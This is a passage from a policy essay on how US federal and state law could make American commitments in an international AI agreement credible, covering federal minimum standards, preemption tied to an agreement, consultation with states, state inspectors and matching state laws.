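Congress could set minimum duties for every developer and let states add to them. This would strengthen Washington's power to keep a promise, since the federal duty would apply in Texas as well as California. If Congress later lost the will to keep the promise and repealed its law, stricter state laws would remain. Most of the sample agreement consists of minimum commitments, which a stricter state rule would not break. But Washington could not make maximum commitments, such as promising a foreign developer that one test would be enough, because states could require more.

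A federal minimum standard works only if Washington cannot easily take away states' freedom to exceed it. In 1967, Congress allowed only California to set stricter car emissions standards, and only with federal permission, which Congress and Trump revoked in 2025. An AI law should therefore let states exceed the federal minimum without needing permission.

Congress could also make the rules uniform while keeping state law as a safeguard. Federal law on medical devices forbids states to impose requirements "different from" the federal ones, which courts have read as allowing matching state rules. An AI statute could do the same. Developers would face one set of duties, and a state's copy would still be in force if the federal version disappeared. But courts in different states might interpret the same words differently, and states would have to update their copies whenever Congress changed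 the original.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal could be adapted to make American promises more credible. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) describes the proposal's "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. If Congress copied the state laws but left them in force, a foreign government would have both a state and a federal source for the same report.

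### Displacement that waits for an agreement

Congress could instead pass a law that overrode conflicting state rules only once an international agreement was in force for the United States. Until then, SB 53 and its counterparts would stay in effect. The law could also stop overriding state rules if the United States left the agreement, so a president who withdrew would bring those rules back.

Neither step would be legally unusual. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law whose effect depended on the president's findings about how other countries treated American exports. State laws have also come back into force after federal ones ended. Congress passed a national bankruptcy law in 1867, which suspended Louisiana's insolvency law. Congress repealed the federal law in 1878, and in 1886 the Court held that Louisiana's law was in operation again.

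This design would let Washington set a uniform rule when it needed one and give it less reason to leave the agreement. Companies that wanted one national standard would also have a reason to support an agreement. But they would prefer the weakest one that qualified, and a president who wanted to cancel state laws might sign a vague declaration to do so. Congress could prevent this by requiring a binding agreement with specified duties, such as incident reports and inspections, or by keeping the final decision for itself.

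Foreign negotiators would also be bargaining over an untested federal system, and federal agencies might be slow to write its rules, as they were for chemical inspections. Congress could create the reporting system immediately and delay only the provisions that override state law.

### Consulting the states before signing

Germany's Lindau Agreement, which lets state officials examine draft treaties, has a partial American equivalent in trade. The 1994 law that carried out the World Trade Organization agreements requires federal trade officials to consult states on matters that affect them. Under that law, only the federal government can sue to overturn a state law for violating the agreements, so foreign companies cannot. For a separate agreement on government purchasing, negotiators sought governors' consent, and 37 states agreed to open some of their contracts to foreign bidders.

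Consultation would mainly show foreign governments whether a promise had support beyond the president's party. It would also reveal practical obstacles in time to deal with them, such as a state law that kept hospital records from inspectors.

Consulting the states would take time and make secrecy harder to keep. A plan to inspect data centres might rest on intelligence that Washington could not share with 50 state governments, and a governor could leak a negotiating position to damage the president. Consulting only the states with large developers or data centres would limit both problems, and a 60-day deadline would stop any one state from delaying the talks indefinitely. Congress could also bar a president who skipped consultation from overriding state laws.

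### State inspectors under federal agreements

The Constitution forbids the federal government to order state officials to inspect data centres, but states can volunteer. Since 1959 federal law has let states take over the licensing and inspection of many radioactive materials if their programmes meet federal requirements, and about 40 have done so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews their work and can take over again if a state does it badly or gives it up. Federal food-labelling law is simpler and lets states enforce the national rules but not change them.

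For AI, such agreements would mostly improve checking. State officials already deal with hospitals, electricity companies and local police, which may hold evidence of an incident that a developer has not reported. State officials could also keep checking if federal enforcement weakened. Federal inspectors could still cover the large data centres.

Foreign partners would have to trust officials whose skills vary, and the federal government would have to pay for their training and security clearances. A federal inspectorate would also have to be ready to take over from any state that pulled out.

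### Matching state laws

States could also create something close to a national standard themselves. In 2013 and 2014, Connecticut and Maine passed food-labelling laws that would take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones, so that neither would bear the cost of acting alone. A state that feared losing data centres to its neighbours could do the same with AI rules, since developers would gain little by moving among states that adopted the same rules on the same day.

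This would protect against a loss of will in Washington, because no president could repeal the state laws. The three frontier laws already nearly match, and California could remove one of the largest differences by shortening its 15-day reporting deadline to 72 hours. But a clause that makes one state's law depend on another's is one sign of an interstate compact, so states that used such a clause and also created a joint regulator might need Congress's consent. States could avoid that risk by passing identical laws without the clause, as they did with the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs much ordinary business across the country.

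Matching state laws would not give a foreign government a treaty partner. Any state could amend its own version, and Congress could override them all at once. Vermont went ahead with its food-labelling law alone, and Congress overrode it before similar laws in Connecticut and Maine could take effect.
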